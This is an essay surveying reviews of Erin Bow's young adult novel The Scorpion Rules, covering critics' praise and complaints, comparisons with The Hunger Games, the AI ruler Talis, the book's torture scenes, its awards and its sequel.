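|---|---|---|
| Publishers Weekly | 15 June 2015 | Greta's voice, and a plot that keeps overturning expectations |
| Kirkus Reviews | 1 July 2015 | Writing that "never falters", even when describing goats |
| Booklist | 1 August 2015 | The imagined world, and a glimpse inside an AI's mind |
| School Library Journal (Emma Carbone) | August 2015 | "Masterful, electric prose", wit and plotting |
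| *Quill and Quire* (Wiersema) | September 2015 | Philosophical questions that never slow the suspense |
| *CM* (Aippersbach) | 21 October 2016 | Spare prose, and politics explained through individual people |

Publishers Weekly, Kirkus Reviews and School Library Journal gave the book starred reviews, which mark outstanding titles. Aippersbach gave it four stars out of four. Wiersema thought it would appeal well beyond the young adult market, and wrote that Bow seems to regard challenging young readers as part of her job.

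These reviews are short and meant mainly to help people decide what to buy. Bloggers wrote at more length about what worked and what didn't, though several of the early bloggers had free copies from the publisher. Candid Cover's *The Scorpion Rules by Erin Bow*, one of the most enthusiastic blog reviews, was part of a promotional blog tour.

### Tired of dystopias

By 2015 many reviewers were tired of dystopian novels about teenagers. The best known was Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* (2008), in which a government makes children fight to the death on television and the heroine becomes the symbol of a revolt. The reviewer for the Children's Book Council admitted being "a bit skeptical" of anything that resembled a dystopia. Romantic Parvenu's reviewer, who had burnt out on the genre years earlier, was bored by the jacket copy but read all of *The Scorpion Rules* in a morning.

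Much of the praise came from readers who had guessed the plot wrongly. Reading the End's reviewer thought she knew roughly where the book was going when Sidney, a straight white boy, chatted with the heroine on the first pages, but he is dead by the end of the chapter. At Fantasy Literature, Tadiana Jones expected a daring escape and a romance between two attractive teenagers, and was "completely wrong".

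Addley Fannin, who reviewed the book for an Alaskan newspaper, the *Fairbanks Daily News-Miner*, explained what was missing from the usual pattern. As Fannin (2015), in *THE SCORPION RULES is YA ''cli-fi'' novel set 400 years from now*, put it, Greta is "no chosen one". She wants to live until she is eighteen and has no plan to destroy a regime. ("Cli-fi" is short for climate fiction.)

Reviewers compared the novel with Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*. Michael Berry called it "a brainier version" of Collins's novel in *Parents' Guide to The Scorpion Rules*, a review for Common Sense Media, which rates books and films for parents. A blogger choosing books for a mock Printz Award, an American prize for young adult literature, wrote in Head Full of Books (2015) that it was much calmer than *The Hunger Games*, even "a bit sedate" in the first half. When a reader asked Candid Cover's reviewer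 about the resemblance, she said the only similarity she could find was that the characters are trying to survive.

Other reviewers compared the book to older science fiction for adults. Giarratano mentioned Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and Writing YA's reviewer thought of *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, Walter M. Miller's novel about monks after a nuclear war, and of HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These comparisons suit the book better. Collins's readers never much doubt that the government should fall, whereas Kirkus Reviews described Bow's subject as what is right "when there is no good answer". Reading the End's reviewer liked that Bow does not hide the benefits of the hostage system, though she considered Talis "kind of a psychopath".

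### Funny and frightening

Publishers Weekly wrote that in many ways Talis "makes the story". Coulter said he had the "most deliciously diabolical voice" in the book and quoted his apology for "the constant crushing surveillance and all that". She enjoyed the contrast between his voice, Greta's formal narration and Elián's drawl. Forever Young Adult's reviewer awarded the novel a bonus point for "Sassy Skynet" and found Talis frightening at heart, but thought he acted more human than many of the people.

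The jokes also make a grim book easier to read. Jana Nyman, the second reviewer at Fantasy Literature, thought the book would be impossible to get through without them. Fannin laughed out loud and argued that the humour makes the dark scenes seem darker.

### Greta, Xie and the international cast

Reviewers welcomed Greta's love for Xie, and several were pleased that Bow treats it as unremarkable. Sarah Burkard, a librarian who reviewed the novel for ALA's GLBT Round Table in October 2015, wrote that Bow handles same-sex couples "as a matter of course", as other novels handle heterosexual ones. Burkard had half expected Greta to come out as asexual, and she warned that readers hoping to share a heroine's "sexual crisis" would be disappointed.

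Reviewers disagreed about whether *The Scorpion Rules* contains a love triangle. Forever Young Adult's reviewer saw "a bit of" one with an unusual resolution. Fannin saw none, because nobody competes for Greta and the bond among the three characters survives her choice. Kirkus Reviews said Elián is not a love interest at all, but that goes too far because Greta has feelings for him as well.

The hostages come from every part of the world, and Nyman noticed that the American is not the lead. She also pointed out that the mixture serves a purpose in the story, because Talis needs the children to know that their actions affect people beyond their own families. Jones singled out Thandi, a proud and touchy African hostage who nevertheless protects the group and is the best judge of how far they can push the rules. Reading the End's reviewer began by asking whether the world needed another "plucky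 white heroine", but the minor characters helped to win her over because each seemed to have a life and worries that did not depend on Greta.

### Where readers disagreed

The sharpest criticism comes from Brightdreamer's Book Reviews, which gave the novel three stars, meaning "Okay". Its reviewer thought the book declined from a "near-divine intervention" around the middle, presumably Talis's arrival, and found the ending neither a proper resolution nor a cliffhanger. Jessica, of the site Cracking the Cover, was milder but also disappointed. She found the book a page-turner for about two thirds of its length, but "then suddenly, it just falls flat". She was unsure whether to blame the pacing or an abrupt change in the plot.

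Berry thought the turn halfway through opened up "a host of new possibilities". Fannin praised the last three chapters for a big twist and a change of narrative style that she called "a real kick in the teeth". Giarratano and Head Full of Books found the book slow to start, the opposite of Jessica's complaint. Aippersbach wrote in her CM review that the tension holds throughout, though she had said on her blog that she "wasn't entirely happy with" the ending, even if it fitted.

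She also wrote on her blog that she thought people's opinion of the novel would depend on which part of the premise interested them most, which may explain why readers split like this. She was most interested in the psychology of children who grow up together knowing that one child's parent may cause another's death. A reader interested mainly in the rebellion may lose interest when Talis arrives, because he takes control of events just as the hostages have begun to resist.

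Greta divided readers even more. Brightdreamer's reviewer found her "whiny and helpless", too slow to see the obvious, and "a passive tool of an oppressive system". The reviewer couldn't understand why the other hostages treat Greta as their leader when Xie is more observant, more defiant and more regal. Candid Cover's reviewer liked Greta because she "doesn't whine or complain", and Berry called her "formidable". Forever Young Adult's reviewer also liked her but thought she might be a little too eager to die.

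Brightdreamer complains that Greta does not solve problems, but overlooks that she ends the crisis by offering herself for the upload. Greta is passive for much of the book. She turns down an escape, and other people start most of the action. But the Precepture has taught her to be passive, which Brightdreamer also overlooks.

Writing YA's reviewer felt "a certain automatic distance" from Greta and the story because Greta's upbringing is so strange that her reasons and emotions are strange too. Elián is the character most like us, yet readers see him only from outside. The reviewer wondered what a few chapters in his voice would have added, but conceded that they might have left readers less room to judge for themselves. Seeing the system through Greta, who accepts it, makes readers ask how easily they would accept it themselves. Publishers Weekly, however, found Greta's voice passionate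 as well as reserved, and Fannin enjoyed hearing it change as Greta does.

Several reviewers found the torture hard to read. Brightdreamer's reviewer thought the second half came close to "torture porn", with physical and emotional suffering that added nothing to the story. Jones found the book compelling but recommended it only to mature older teenagers and adults. A comment under her review quotes a critic in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, who called the book a triumph and said one scene "will change the way you think about apples forever". Romantic Parvenu's reviewer was horrified by how calmly the adults tortured a child on a live broadcast, as if they were directing a film that might win an Oscar. She thought this would affect adult readers more than teenagers.

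The length of these scenes is a matter of taste, but the apple press advances the story. It shows what a hostage is worth to an enemy who captures her, and in the sequel Greta's perfect memory of it endangers her mind.

Adults and teenagers may also disagree about how old readers should be. On Common Sense Media, the one parent who left a review set the minimum age at 18, while two young reviewers set it at 13 on average. The Junior Library Guild, which selects books for libraries, lists "Mild Violence" and "Torture" in its content notice.

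### Prizes

*The Scorpion Rules* won the Canadian Library Association's young adult award in 2016 (CanLit for Little Canadians, *2016 CLA Book Awards*, 2016). Susin Nielsen's *We Are All Made of Molecules* was the runner-up, or honour book. The association's announcement of 15 April calls the prize the "Book of the Year for Young Adult Award" (Librarianship.ca, *Canadian Library Association Books Awards Announced*, 2016), while Christchurch City Libraries' page is titled *Young Adult Canadian Book Award*. Kenneth Oppel's *The Nest* won the association's separate Book of the Year for Children award that year.

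Bow's novel won the 2016 Monica Hughes Award for Science Fiction and Fantasy, worth $5,000, over *The Nest* and three other finalists. The Canadian Children's Book Centre's *Monica Hughes Award for Science Fiction and Fantasy* lists her *Sorrow's Knot* only as a finalist, though some accounts of her career say it won the award in 2014. Both awards ended in 2016, so Bow was the last author to win either.

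Kirkus Reviews named the novel one of its best teen books of 2015. According to Bow's website, it also made best-of-the-year lists from the CBC, *The Globe and Mail* and two bookselling chains. It was shortlisted for the Amy Mathers Award, which is for Canadian novels for teenagers, and for two readers' choice awards, Ontario's White Pine and the Manitoba Young Readers' Choice.

The American Library Association's young adult division chose *The Scorpion Rules* as a 2016 Quick Pick for Reluctant Young Adult Readers. The choice is surprising because the novel is full of Stoic philosophy, though its sentences are simple. TeachingBooks gives it a reading level of 4.7, which means it should suit a child in the fourth grade. TeachingBooks also lists the Manitoba award as being for grades 5 to 8, and pupils in those grades are mostly younger than the readers Jones had in mind.

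### The sequel

There is little evidence of how critics received *The Swan Riders*. The Kirkus Reviews review of 15 July 2016 was as enthusiastic as before: "Brilliant and compelling: don't miss this." The reviewer defended the slow opening and praised the mixture of small human dramas and intense political plotting, as well as the "extraordinary conclusion". The reviewer's only criticism was that a few references "seem too now" for a story set centuries in the future, but they decided that this did not matter at all.

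### Later readers

Romantic Parvenu's reviewer, who read the first novel in 2020, barely discussed Talis. She read it as a story about love and giving up one's self for love, and insisted that the book is not about "rebelling against tyrannical robot overlords".

Brightdreamer's reviewer found Talis harder to ignore. The review opens with an aside that AI is currently destroying the world, and mentions its environmental harm. The Utterances had delighted many critics, but this reviewer thought they sounded "too much like modern immature self-important techbros" (a mocking word for men in the technology industry), and that real techbros were doing too much damage for the jokes to be funny. The reviewer still granted that Talis had good intentions at the start, and credited Bow for not magically repairing the world at the end.

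This is one reader's view and does not show that general opinion has turned against Talis, but it contrasts sharply with the reviews of 2015. Critics then compared him with machines from films, and Reading the End's reviewer ended by jokingly asking whether we should "just let an AI be in charge of our weapons systems". The comparison with techbros also suits the plot, since Talis began as a man who wanted to save the world.

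One commenter at Fantasy Literature thought the novel would make a great text for a philosophy course, and not only for teenagers. No scholarly study of either book has turned up, nor has any sign that anyone has used them in debates about AI.
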